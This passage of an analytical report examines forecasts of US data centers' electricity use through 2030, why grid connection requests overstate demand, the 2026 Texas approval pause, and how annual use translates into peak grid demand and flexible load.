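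Factories have so far added less to electricity sales than forecasters expect them to add in the coming years. The IEA expects new semiconductor and battery plants, and companies moving production back to the United States, to raise industrial use through 2030. Industrial sales rose by 25 TWh in 2024 but by only 8 TWh in 2025. According to Enerdata, the EIA forecast in October that growth would rise from 1.2% in 2026 to 2.7% in 2027. Developers have proposed large factories in Texas and the mid-Atlantic states, but the EIA says it is uncertain when they will start operating.

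Electric heating and vehicles are harder to identify in the figures. Replacing a gas furnace with a heat pump, which heats a home by moving warmth in from outside, raises residential sales in a cold month, but so does cold weather, and the two effects are hard to separate. Home car charging also counts as residential sales, so the 0.3 TWh growth in the EIA's transportation sector in 2025 doesn't show how much electricity cars are adding.

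Oil and gas producers are another source of growth, especially in western Texas and New Mexico, where companies are connecting pumps, compressors and drilling rigs to the grid instead of running them on engines. The EIA's monthly sales figures combine extraction with factories in the industrial sector, so a rise in industrial sales does not prove that manufacturing is reviving.

Commercial sales also include electricity sold to bitcoin miners, according to Facilities Dive, but Berkeley Lab leaves miners out of its estimates. A jump in commercial sales in a state with many mines may therefore have little to do with AI. The EIA's estimated range for mining's electricity use in 2023 is about 68 TWh wide, more than the growth in data centers' use in 2025, so it is unclear how much mining has added since.

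The mix of growth also depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. The Climate Leadership Council, a policy organization, cites projections to 2050 in which data centers add 752 TWh. Population, income and economic growth add 595 TWh in homes and businesses, electric vehicles add 519 TWh and industry adds 445 TWh. Data centers account for 33% of that growth, the same share as in Berkeley Lab's calculation for 2030. The figure for vehicles assumes about 97 million electric vehicles on US roads.

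## Judging forecasts of future shares

Published forecasts of US data centers' electricity use in 2030 range from about 390 TWh to 843 TWh. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2025 is 234 TWh, so even the lowest forecast implies growth of two-thirds in five years.

The most quoted forecasts come from Berkeley Lab, the IEA, BloombergNEF and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research nonprofit. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford et al., 2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, a range about 60% higher than the scenarios in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024). BloombergNEF expects 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026).

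| Forecast | Published | Built from | Use in 2030 | Share in 2030 | Average increase per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab (Smith and colleagues) | June 2026 | Chip and server shipments | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | 11.8% (9.5% to 15.3%) | 83 TWh (57 to 122) |
| EPRI (Wilson and colleagues) | February 2026 | Sites operating, under construction and planned | About 390 to 800 TWh | 9% to 17% | 31 to 113 TWh |
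| IEA, 2025 edition | Early 2025 | Chip and server shipments | About 430 TWh | About 9% | 41 TWh |
| IEA, latest | 2026 | Same | About 434 TWh | About 9% | 42 TWh |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | Planned sites | About 550 to 660 TWh | 12% (20% in 2035) | 60 to 82 TWh |

Some of these figures are calculated from the forecasters' numbers. The IEA's latest figure adds the roughly 210 TWh of growth it expects by 2030 to its 224 TWh for 2025. BloombergNEF's 12% share equals 550 TWh if total electricity use grows about 2% a year, or 660 TWh if total use reaches the 5,500 TWh that Berkeley Lab assumes.

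Each forecaster assumes its own total for US electricity use, so a higher share can mean less electricity. The top of EPRI's range is 17%, or 800 terawatt-hours, while the top of Berkeley Lab's is 15.3%, or 843 terawatt-hours.

The last column shows that the forecasters disagree about how much data centers' electricity use will grow each year. It grew by about 42 TWh in 2025. The IEA's forecast will be right if it grows by the same amount every year until 2030, while Berkeley Lab's main case requires an average yearly increase twice as large.

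### Berkeley Lab's scenarios, one assumption at a time

Berkeley Lab gave only a range in its 2024 report. The 2026 edition adds a main case and four scenarios that each change one part of it, so readers can see which assumptions matter.

| Scenario | What changes | Use in 2030 | Difference from main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | Nothing | 649 TWh | |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 TWh | −71 TWh |
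| More custom chips | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +15 TWh |
| Shorter life | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh | −59 TWh |
| Higher inference energy | Idle power and inference utilization of 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +133 TWh |
| All the low values | 15% fewer chips, 4-year life, training utilization of 75% instead of 80% | 521 TWh | −128 TWh |
| All the high values | 15% more custom chips, 5.5-year life, 30% idle power and inference utilization, 85% training utilization | 843 TWh | +194 TWh |

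The biggest change comes from varying idle power and inference utilization, the two inputs to the server-power formula with the weakest evidence. The scenario that varies them has the same number of servers as the main case, so the gap of 133 TWh, more than half of what data centers used in 2025, would remain even if future chip sales were known perfectly.

The scenario with fewer chips allows for the possibility that market researchers may keep lowering their forecasts of unit sales, as they have since 2023, and that some of the chips Berkeley Lab counts as American may end up abroad. The scenario with more custom chips moves toward the forecast from Omdia, the rival data firm. That forecast is much higher than IDC's but may include chips unrelated to AI.

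The effect of a shorter server life depends on how many servers companies buy. Smith and colleagues assume that shipments stay the same, reasoning that companies already plan their purchases around how long they expect servers to last. With shipments unchanged, a shorter life leaves fewer servers running. If companies bought extra servers to replace the worn-out ones, most of the 59 TWh reduction would disappear.

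The single changes account for nearly all of the gap between the main case and the low case, but not the gap between the main case and the high case. Fewer chips and a shorter server life would cut 130 TWh if their effects added up, but the low case is 128 TWh below the main one, because retiring servers a year early removes less electricity use when there are fewer of them. On the high side, the two single changes add up to 148 TWh, but the high case is 194 TWh above the main one. The rest comes from longer server life, busier training servers and the extra power that each additional chip draws.

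Berkeley Lab's researchers call their range of 521 to 843 TWh a "stress test" and attach no probability to it. People often read it as if the lab were, say, 90% sure that the answer lies inside it. The researchers think it unlikely that every input would reach its extreme at once. If each of the four inputs in the low case independently had a one in ten chance of being that low, the chance of all four being that low would be one in 10,000. Real inputs are probably not independent, since a company that keeps its chips busier may buy fewer of them, but nobody has measured how they vary together.

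The true figure could also fall outside the range, because the scenarios leave out many possibilities. None of them has more GPUs than IDC forecasts. The highest idle power tested is 30%, although some industry experts suggested 50%. The 15% cut in chips is much smaller than the recent revisions to IDC's forecast for 2030. The researchers left out technological breakthroughs, market shifts, new regulation and shortages of grid power, because any numbers for them would have been speculative.

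### Counting chips or counting building plans

Berkeley Lab and the IEA base their forecasts on chip and server sales, while EPRI, BloombergNEF and most utilities start from planned buildings, so the two kinds of forecast can be wrong for different reasons.

Chip forecasts do not count the same project twice, because a company can install a chip only once, however many sites it is considering. Factory output also limits these forecasts. IDC's analysts told Smith and colleagues that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each chip, currently limits sales. They therefore forecast high-end GPUs as if every future one were equivalent to Nvidia's current B300. A future chip may contain twice as much silicon, but it will also draw about twice the power, so the electricity forecast can be right even if the number of chips is wrong.

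Forecasts based on chip orders are weaker over longer periods because orders reach only six months to two years ahead, and everything after that is the analysts' judgment. IDC's server forecast ends in 2029, so Berkeley Lab extended the trend to estimate 2030. Chip forecasts also assume that each chip will be installed in a building with power.

Planned buildings give more information about location and timing, but the forecaster has to decide which plans are likely to be built. EPRI's low scenario counts most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high scenario counts all projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning (Marshall 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

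For a region with 10 GW of data centers under construction, 10 GW in advanced planning and 30 GW in early planning, the low rule would give at most 12.5 GW and the high rule would give 29 GW. Nearly a third of the high figure would come from early-planning projects, which may have little more than an option on land. If developers announced another 30 GW of early plans, the high figure would rise by 9 GW and the low figure would not change.

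Many data center projects fall behind schedule. A February report by the research firm Sightline Climate, which Marshall cites, found that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 might be late or never built. In *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, the clean-energy nonprofit RMI gives a later Sightline estimate of up to half. It also cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, which found that builders had not started on more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027. Some of that capacity could still open on time, since a data center can be built in about a year, according to Canary Media.

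One way to test a utility's forecast is to compare the two approaches. Canary Media reports that the consultancy Grid Strategies did this and concluded that utilities' figures for data centers could be up to 40% too high. According to RMI, the firm estimated the excess at 25 GW by 2030. If both figures describe the same comparison, utilities expect nearly 90 GW of new data center demand, while other methods give a little over 60 GW.

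BloombergNEF's forecast of 12% for 2030 is almost the same as Berkeley Lab's 11.8%, even though they use different kinds of data. That agreement is better evidence than two similar results from one method would be, but it isn't conclusive. The IEA uses broadly the same method as Berkeley Lab, yet its forecast is a third lower. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about future shipments.

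### Why connection requests overstate demand

Before a data center can draw power, its developer asks the local utility for a connection of a certain size. Utilities add up these requests, and news reports often present the totals as if they were forecasts.

Requesting a grid connection has usually cost little, so developers apply in several places. Suppose a company wants to build one 500 MW campus and applies to three utilities to see which can connect it first. Together, the utilities report 1,500 MW of requests. The company builds one campus, which draws 250 MW on average, half of what it requested. Actual demand is a sixth of the requested total, even though each utility counted correctly. The utilities cannot easily spot the overlap because, as RMI notes, developers generally do not disclose their alternative sites.

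Other requests come from developers who have no customer yet. They secure land and a place in the queue, hoping to sell or lease the site to a technology company. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, argues that this business model makes forecasts too high.

RMI gives three examples of how far requests can be from commitments:

- **Georgia.** In May 2026, Georgia Power's list of large projects added up to more than 68 GW of possible demand in 2032, about four times the highest demand the company has ever met. More than 60 GW of that was at an early stage, with no binding contract. Before 2021, the company connected about 100 MW of large projects a year.
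- **Ohio.** Developers had asked the utility AEP Ohio for 30 GW, almost three times its usual peak of 10.5 GW. In 2025, the state's regulator approved a tariff that requires data centers to show they can pay, to cover the cost of studies and to pay a fee if they back out. Developers then signed contracts for only 5.6 GW of new demand.
- **Texas.** The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, checked large customers that were due to connect between 2022 and 2024. They were about 220 days late on average, and data centers reached only about half of the load they had requested.

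Some of the other 24 GW in the Ohio figures may have been real projects, because a strict tariff can push projects into another state, where they still add to national demand. AEP Ohio already had 12.2 GW under contract, so its total of 17.8 GW through 2035 is 1.7 times its usual peak.

Some grid operators now discount requests systematically. ERCOT's adjusted forecast delays contracted projects by 180 days and counts half of their requested load. The delay pushes some projects past the end of the decade, so the forecast for 2030 includes only 37% of the load customers requested. PJM requires firm commitments from projects due within three years, and it discounts later ones that have not reached milestones such as control of a site. A new Pennsylvania law lets the state's regulator see contracts between utilities and their customers, partly to catch projects that appear in more than one territory.

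Forecasts that are too high lead to overbuilding that customers pay for, while forecasts that are too low raise the risk of blackouts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) reviews what states do when a utility builds for a customer who never arrives, and concludes that tariffs like Ohio's are the strongest protection available.

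### Have forecasts been too high or too low?

Koomey and four co-authors wrote *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026) for regulators, together with GridLab, a nonprofit that gives technical advice on the grid. They argue that both the amount of computing people will want and the electricity each unit of computing will need are uncertain, and that duplicate connection requests inflate forecasts. They also note that, for decades, people have overestimated how much energy information technology uses. They advise regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth in their region, and not to repeat striking numbers they have not checked.

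In the best-known case, two analysts claimed in 1999 that the internet would use half of US electricity within a decade. A Berkeley Lab team that included Koomey showed that the claim was wrong. Even in 2020, data centers used only about 2%. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says utilities made a similar mistake in the 1970s. They expected demand to keep rising as it had for two decades and built for that growth, missing the signs that the economy was slowing and industry was changing.

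Nvidia paid for the 2025 guide that Koomey co-wrote for the Bipartisan Policy Center, and AMD, Amazon and Microsoft fund some of Koomey's other work. It is hard to say which way this funding would push a forecast, because these companies want investors to expect growth but don't want regulators to worry about it.

Forecasts have also been too low. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that data centers' electricity use would stay almost flat, rising from about 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020. The projection was close for 2020, when data centers used about 2% of US electricity, or about 75 TWh. Companies were moving their computing into large, efficient sites, and the savings offset the growth in work. But by 2023 use had more than doubled, to 168 TWh, partly because of AI servers, so a forecast that extended the flat trend into the 2020s would have been far too low.

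Efficiency gains could offset growth again, but probably not soon. Thomas Wilson of EPRI told Marshall that a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to make much difference to electricity demand through 2028.

The other argument that forecasts are too low is that forecasters keep raising them. EPRI's range rose by 60% in less than two years. BloombergNEF now expects data centers to need 194 GW in 2035, 83% more than it forecast in December 2025. Utilities' forecasts of five-year growth in national peak demand rose from 24 GW to 166 GW in three years, according to a summary of Grid Strategies' work in *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads* (2025). The EIA also raised its long-term demand projections this year, largely because of data center servers, according to Synapse Energy Economics' *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity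 affordability across the economy*.

The 166 GW is forecast growth in national peak load. RMI writes that peak load itself could grow sixfold to 166 GW, but it was the growth forecast that became more than six times as large. Grid Strategies puts that growth at 3.7% a year, which implies that peak demand is already more than 800 GW.

The upward revisions are weaker evidence of future electricity use than they seem, because the biggest ones are in forecasts based on building plans, which rise whenever developers announce more projects, whether or not anyone builds them. Forecasts based on chips have changed much less. For example, the IEA's figure for 2030 has gone from about 430 to 434 TWh.

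Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projected that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in 2028. The lab's new estimate for 2024 is near the bottom of the range it had projected for that year. Its new main case for 2028, 464 TWh, is still in the middle of the earlier range for that year, because the lab now expects faster growth from a lower starting point.

That stability came from large changes in the inputs that happened to cancel out. Compared with the 2024 report, Smith and colleagues project about 20% more server shipments in 2028, count custom chips for the first time, expect far fewer GPUs and assume that inference servers are half as busy.

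### How the EIA's forecast for 2026 and 2027 changed

Short-range forecasts are easier to check because the EIA publishes a new one every month. The table gives its forecasts of total US consumption over the past year. The growth rates are from Colman (2026), *EIA projects US electricity demand growth through 2027*, for January and Enerdata for October. The totals are from Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) for February, EnergyNow (2026) for June, Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026) for August and the Arizona Daily Star for September.

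| Edition | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | | | 1% | 3% |
| February | 4,268 TWh | 4,372 TWh | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| June | 4,271 TWh | 4,397 TWh | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| August | 4,268 TWh | 4,391 TWh | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| September | 4,270 TWh | 4,349 TWh | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| October | | | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| November | 4,306 TWh | 4,370 TWh | 2.1% | 1.5% |

Expected growth in 2027 halved between June and November, but the forecast level for that year fell by only 27 TWh, or 0.6%. Much of the apparent slowdown comes from the hot summer, which raised use in 2026 and so raised the starting point for 2027. Expected growth over 2026 and 2027 together fell by about a quarter, from 202 TWh in the June edition to 154 TWh in November's.

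Texas accounts for much of the change in these forecasts. EIA analysts explain that the agency's February baseline relied on PJM's and ERCOT's load forecasts, so when ERCOT reassesses its queue, that affects the national figure. In late 2025, the EIA cut its forecast of 2026 generation from 4,382 to 4,327 TWh in a single month, apparently because of Texas, according to Utility Dive. By November 2026 the forecast was almost 4,390 TWh, about where it had been a year earlier.

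#### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data center waiting to connect to the grid. Approvals would stop until the audit was done (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The queue held more than 1,800 projects requesting 474 GW, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the requested capacity, which is nearly three times the 148 GW of connections that Berkeley Lab calculates all US data centers will need in 2030.

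ERCOT responded to Gov. Abbott's order by delaying Batch Zero, its first review of large interconnection requests as a group, according to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many other projects.

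Within days, the EIA cut its forecast of load growth in Texas in 2027 from 14% to 6% in its August outlook. The Texas grid delivers roughly 500 TWh a year, so the cut is about 40 TWh, or 1% of US electricity use. That is close to the 48 TWh the EIA cut from its forecast of national growth between June and November, although it changed other assumptions too. The agency said in September that, even with the pause, the region including Texas would account for the largest share of growth in US electricity sales, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

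The pause may be short. State environmental regulators resumed reviewing data center permits in November, though that process is separate from connecting to the grid (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). By November 5, ERCOT had answers from 433 of the 465 large customers in its audit, representing about 177 GW of requests, and it planned to publish its final report on December 10 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027*, 2026). The 177 GW is not an updated total for the 474 GW queue, because the audit tally covers far fewer projects. ERCOT officials have said that the pause could also affect their next long-term load forecast (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

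### Checks to apply to any forecast

- Check the publication date against events. Berkeley Lab, EPRI and BloombergNEF all published their forecasts for 2030 before the Texas pause. A few months' delay may matter little by 2030, but a forecast for 2027 from before August is out of date.
- Convert gigawatts to terawatt-hours and see whether the share still makes sense. If BloombergNEF's 194 GW for 2035 were average demand, data centers would use 1,700 TWh, and a 20% share would require US electricity use to double. If total use grows 2% a year instead, 20% is about 1,020 TWh, or an average of 117 GW. The 194 GW must therefore be capacity or peak demand, of which data centers would use about 60% on average.
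- Compare the first few years with official forecasts for the whole sector. Berkeley Lab's main case goes from about 302 TWh in 2026 to 464 TWh in 2028, an increase of about 80 TWh a year. The EIA expects the entire commercial sector, including data centers, to add only about 44 TWh in 2027. One of them is likely to be well off, and sales data will start to show which during 2027.
- Separate signed contracts from requests, and discount both. Applying ERCOT's 37% to Georgia Power's 68 GW would leave about 25 GW, still about one and a half times the company's record peak. Even that is probably too high, because ERCOT worked out its discounts for projects that were much further along.
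- Ask whether a range comes with probabilities. If it doesn't, the ends are scenarios and the middle is not necessarily the most likely result. The EIA's administrator describes EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) as a tool for studying alternative futures, "not a set of predictions."
- Find out who gains if people believe the number. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build, and developers need investors and customers. State lawmakers and regulators were already asking in 2025 whether they could trust utilities' forecasts, as Levy (2025) reported for the Associated Press.
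- Look for a published record of past errors. The EIA reviews its old projections in a periodic retrospective, and ERCOT used its own misses to set its discounts. A forecaster who has never compared an old forecast with what happened has no good basis for choosing the width of a new range.

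## Turning annual use into peak demand

Forecasters usually give data centers' electricity use in terawatt-hours a year, but grid shortages occur in certain hours and are measured in gigawatts. Converting annual use into peak demand requires assumptions about how evenly data centers draw power over the year and how much of their grid connections they use. A poor assumption about either can make the result wrong by a factor of two.

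### Why equal use can mean unequal peaks

In *Beyond the Headlines*, Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) put the load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) at 80% to 90% for data centers and 30% to 40% for homes. They work at the consultancy E3, and the data center company CloudHQ paid for the study.

Data centers' annual electricity use grew by about 42 TWh in 2025. That is 4.8 GW on average and, at a load factor of 85%, 5.6 GW at their own peak. If households had added the same 42 TWh at a load factor of 35%, their peak would have risen by 13.7 GW.

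A customer's effect on the grid's peak depends on how much it draws in the hour when total demand is highest. An office tower that draws 20 MW at 2 p.m. and 8 MW at 6:30 p.m. adds only 8 MW to an evening peak. Households also peak at slightly different times, so their combined peak is lower than the sum of their individual peaks. A data center draws close to its maximum at almost any hour, so differences in timing reduce its contribution to the peak much less.

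Steady use also spreads the cost of power plants and lines over more kilowatt-hours. Bertolacini and colleagues modeled 100 MW of new capacity in Virginia and found that a data center's bills would pay for it in about 13 years, roughly three years sooner than homes' bills would. It is less certain whether other customers gain. In the main case, the data center pays $37 million more than it costs to serve, but if the new power supply is more expensive, it pays $92 million less than it costs to serve.

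### Daily and seasonal patterns

Electricity demand in the Lower 48 states reached a record 759,180 MW on July 29, 2025, according to the EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025). The previous day's peak was 1 GW lower and came between 6 and 7 p.m. Eastern time. Regional grids peaked at similar hours in the summer of 2026, PJM between 5 and 6 p.m. on July 2 and Texas at 6 p.m. on July 22.

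| Customers | Over a day | Average demand, April to July 2025 | Early on a hot evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | Lowest overnight, highest from late afternoon | Up 67% | Near their highest |
| Offices, shops, schools | Highest in working hours | Up 24%, including data centers | Falling as buildings close |
| Factories | Depends on shifts; some run day and night | Up 8% | Near average, unless they cut back for payment |
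| Data centers | Nearly level, though some AI sites swing | Computing steady, cooling up | Near average, plus extra cooling |

Few operators publish hourly readings, so the EIA's assumption that server demand is flat through the day is based more on how data centers work than on measurements. The assumption fits some kinds of computing better than others.

It fits cloud services well. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025), Idaho National Laboratory's classification of big electricity customers, describes cloud sites as having a consistently high load with very little fluctuation.

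It fits AI inference less well, because people send more requests at some hours than at others. Power demand still varies less than the computing does, because a server draws a lot of power even when idle. With Berkeley Lab's assumptions, the eight-chip server in the earlier example draws 3.06 kW at 20% utilization and 4.08 kW at 40%, so doubling the computing raises power by only a third. If the server averaged 20% utilization over the year and reached 40% in its busiest hour, its load factor would be 75%.

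AI training fits the assumption worst because it runs in batches, with pauses and ramp-downs between jobs. For a hypothetical 1.5 GW training site, Fitzmaurice and colleagues describe demand moving between 10% and 70% of peak capacity within several minutes, a swing of up to 900 MW. They treat a load as fast-changing if it regularly moves by 50 MW within an hour.

Such swings make it harder to keep the grid's voltage and frequency steady, which is a separate problem from having enough power plants to meet peak demand. The swings partly cancel out when many sites run unrelated jobs, but they can pull a single site's load factor well below 80%. A site that spent equal time at 10% and 70% of its capacity would have a load factor of 57%.

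The EIA's flat profile also leaves out cooling, an omission that matters most at the peak. If cooling needs twice its average power on the hottest afternoon, an efficient large site draws about 7% more than its annual average and an inefficient small one draws at least 30% more.

### Data centers' share of the peak hour

Including line losses, power plants have to send out an average of about 23 GW for data centers' 2024 use and about 28 GW for their 2025 use.

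Utilities in the Lower 48 states supplied 4,346,875 GWh in the 52 weeks to July 4, 2026, according to EEI (2026), the trade association of investor-owned utilities. That is an average of 498 GW. The peak was 759 GW, so the load factor was about 66%.

| Moment | Total demand | Data centers at 23 GW (2024 use) | Data centers at 28 GW (2025 use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the year | 498 GW | 4.7% | 5.7% |
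| Record hour, July 29, 2025 | 759 GW | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Quiet spring night | About 350 GW | 6.6% | 8.1% |

The 350 GW is an assumption. Sales to customers averaged about 410 GW in April 2025, and demand in the middle of the night is well below the average for the month.

Data centers' share of annual use therefore overstates their share of the national summer peak and understates their share of demand when it is lowest. Extra cooling narrows the gap at the peak. With cooling doubled at every site in the peak hour, their share of the peak would rise from 3.7% to 4.0% if all sites were as efficient as the best large ones, and to 4.8% if all were as inefficient as the small ones.

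Peak demand in 2026 may well have already passed the 759 GW record. EEI reports that weekly output reached 100,996 GWh in the week to July 4, 2026, an average of 601 GW. A peak of 790 GW would lower data centers' share only from 3.7% to 3.6%. Growth in their own use affects the share more. If data centers use about 302 TWh in 2026, as Berkeley Lab projects, they would take about 36.5 GW from power plants, or 4.6% of a 790 GW peak.

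Data centers' share of growth in peak demand can also differ from their share of growth in annual use. The national peak rose by 14 GW from July 2024 to July 2025, while data centers' average demand, including line losses, rose by about 5 GW. That is 36% of the increase in the peak, compared with 51% of the growth in annual sales. The 36% could easily have been different, because each year's peak depends on a single hot day. If July 2025 had been a little cooler, the same 5 GW could have been all of the growth.

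### What data centers request and what they draw

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab apply their estimate that data centers use 50% of their interconnection capacity to their main projection for 2030, 649 TWh:

649 TWh ÷ 8.76 = 74 GW of average demand

74 GW ÷ 0.5 = 148 GW of interconnection capacity

At 70% use, the same electricity requires only 106 GW of connections. The 42 GW difference is nearly as much as the roughly 44 GW that the 50% rule gives for all US data centers in 2024.

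| What the figure measures | GW in 2030, from 649 TWh |
|---|---|
| Average demand | 74 |
| Data centers' own peak, at an 85% load factor | 87 |
| Interconnection capacity, at 70% use | 106 |
| Interconnection capacity, at 50% use | 148 |

Writers often confuse these measures. E3's *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024) converts energy forecasts into capacity by assuming a load factor of 86%, which would turn 649 TWh into 86 GW. That is a sensible estimate of how much data centers would draw at their own peak, but it is 62 GW less than the 148 GW they would have requested under Berkeley Lab's rule. A reader comparing the two figures could conclude that the forecasters disagree about growth, even though both figures assume the same annual electricity use.

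Annual energy use can also change without a change in capacity. In Berkeley Lab's scenario with higher power use for inference, data centers use 782 TWh in 2030, but the lab keeps capacity at 148 GW because the equipment is the same. Average use of the connections would rise to 60% of their capacity. At 70%, data centers would use 908 TWh, 40% more than in the main case.

#### Why utilization is low

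Smith and colleagues attribute the 50% to spare equipment and maintenance. Energy Central's *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* summarizes a longer explanation from Tyler Norris, the Duke researcher who led the study *Rethinking Load Growth*. He argues that people confuse three measures: load factor, utilization rate (average demand as a share of capacity) and uptime (the share of the time that a site is working). A site with a 90% load factor might run at only about 72% of its true capacity, which would be the case if its peak demand were 80% of capacity (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72).

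New sites also take time to fill with servers. A campus with a 100 MW connection and less than half its equipment installed might average 36 MW and peak at 40 MW, giving it a load factor of 90% but a utilization of 36%. If capacity grows by 22% a year, as Berkeley Lab projects, about 18% of it is less than a year old at any time. Norris also attributes low utilization to oversized designs, changing workloads, and downtime for maintenance and failed hardware.

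Utilities and developers have often described data centers as running close to full power. Duke Energy told North Carolina regulators in 2024 that data centers operate at a consistent load factor all day and all year. Amazon has told Indiana regulators that a 2,250 MW campus there could have a 90% load factor. If that means the campus would draw 90% of 2,250 MW on average, it would use 17.7 TWh a year, compared with 9.9 TWh at 50%.

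Much of this dispute comes from mixing up two measures. E3's 80% to 90% is a load factor and Berkeley Lab's 50% is a utilization rate, so both can be right. A site with an 85% load factor and 50% utilization has a peak equal to 59% of its capacity. It is still unclear whether new AI campuses will use more of their connected capacity than older sites have. Smith and colleagues report that the industry is trying to raise utilization with better power systems and closer management of demand. Norris's case rests on limited data, and a planner who assumed utilization would stay at 50% would underestimate peak demand if those efforts worked.

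The local substation has to be able to deliver the maximum load a data center's contract allows, but a region's power plants only have to meet the combined amount its customers actually draw at the same time. Sizing both for the contracted maximum would result in too much generation.

### How much load the grid could take if it were flexible

Flexible load is demand that a customer can cut or move to another time when the grid is short of power. Grids have spare capacity in all but a few hours of the year, so they need fewer new power plants to serve a new customer that is willing to avoid those hours.

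In a 2025 Duke study, Norris and colleagues estimated how much room the grid has for new load. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities that serve about 95% of US peak load. For each authority, they treated the highest demand it had met in summer and in winter as its limit for that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it the operator would have to cut to stay under the limit.

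Suppose a region with a peak of 100 GW adds 5 GW of data centers, which cut their use when needed to keep total demand from exceeding 100 GW. They can run at full power whenever existing demand is 95 GW or less. When it is 97 GW, they cut 2 GW, and when it is 100 GW, they cut all 5 GW. If they make cuts in 40 hours a year, averaging 2.5 GW, they lose 100 GWh, or 0.23% of the 43,800 GWh they would otherwise use.

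Norris and colleagues raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its annual electricity:

| Share of the new load's electricity cut | New load the grids could take | Average hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

The number of affected hours looks high next to the percentages because most cuts are partial. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new load keeps at least half its power. The average cut lasts about two hours.

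The 98 GW figure is the most quoted result, for example in Latitude Media's *The potential for flexible data centers*. It is for load that runs constantly outside the cuts, so it should be compared with data centers' average demand, which grows by 47 GW from 2025 to 2030 in Berkeley Lab's main case. Nationally, then, there is room for about twice the projected growth. Comparing the 98 GW with interconnection capacity, which grows by about 95 GW over the same years under the 50% rule, wrongly makes the room look barely sufficient.

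The national sum can mislead because spare capacity in one region does little for another. The method also assumes that a grid can supply its record demand at any time, but operators take power plants out of service for repairs in spring and autumn, when demand is low. A large constant load would leave fewer weeks of low demand for that work. The 98 GW is therefore an upper estimate of what flexibility could do, and it does not account for the limits of individual transmission lines.

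### Whether data centers will cut

#### Local lines

A region can have plenty of spare generation while the line to a particular site has no capacity left. According to *Flexible Data Centers* (2025), a Google-funded study by Camus with Princeton and encoord, data centers wait three to seven years for a connection, although a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build. The study identifies transmission as one of two main bottlenecks. It proposes that data centers accept connections that the utility can limit at certain times and bring their own generating capacity, which would let them reach full operation years sooner.

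Small data centers can run into limits on local distribution lines. NREL, a federal energy laboratory, cites a prediction that inference will make up 90% of AI workloads by 2030 and will need many data centers under 20 MW close to users. Utilities would often have to serve these from distribution lines that are already short of capacity. The Duke method does not capture these limits because it uses the total demand of each balancing authority.

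#### Contracts and the value of computing

Whether an operator can cut its power use depends on whose computing it runs. Fitzmaurice and colleagues give the example of a 400 MW cloud site whose owner can postpone non-urgent work and send the rest to data centers in other regions. The operator of a 200 MW campus that rents space to many companies can't do this, because cutting its tenants' power would break their contracts. AI training sites can cause problems for the grid when their power use swings, but they may also be among the easiest to turn down because they can delay jobs.

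Even when data centers can cut their power use, high electricity prices may not make it worthwhile. During the July 2026 heat wave, the wholesale price at PJM's West Hub reached $479.27 per megawatt-hour, as Micek (2026) reported for S&P Global. At that price, an eight-chip server drawing its full 10.2 kW uses about $5 of electricity an hour. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the server earns $16 in that hour. Switching it off would be more profitable only if electricity cost more than about $1,570 per megawatt-hour. Operators are therefore more likely to accept cuts in exchange for a faster connection than for a few hours of high prices.

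#### Backup generators

Most large data centers can switch to their own diesel generators without stopping work, which cuts their demand on the grid.

Fitzmaurice and colleagues describe a 65 MW government site with enough fuel to run at full load for about three days, but its operators reserve the generators for emergencies and would not run them to help the grid. Air-quality permits also commonly restrict how many hours a year diesel generators may run. Hot spells also last longer than one afternoon. In Texas, demand averaged a record 74.5 GW over the week ending August 22, 2026, according to the EIA's *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (2026). That is 82% of the highest hourly demand the grid had ever met, so a site might have to cut back every evening for days.

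#### Trials in 2025 and 2026

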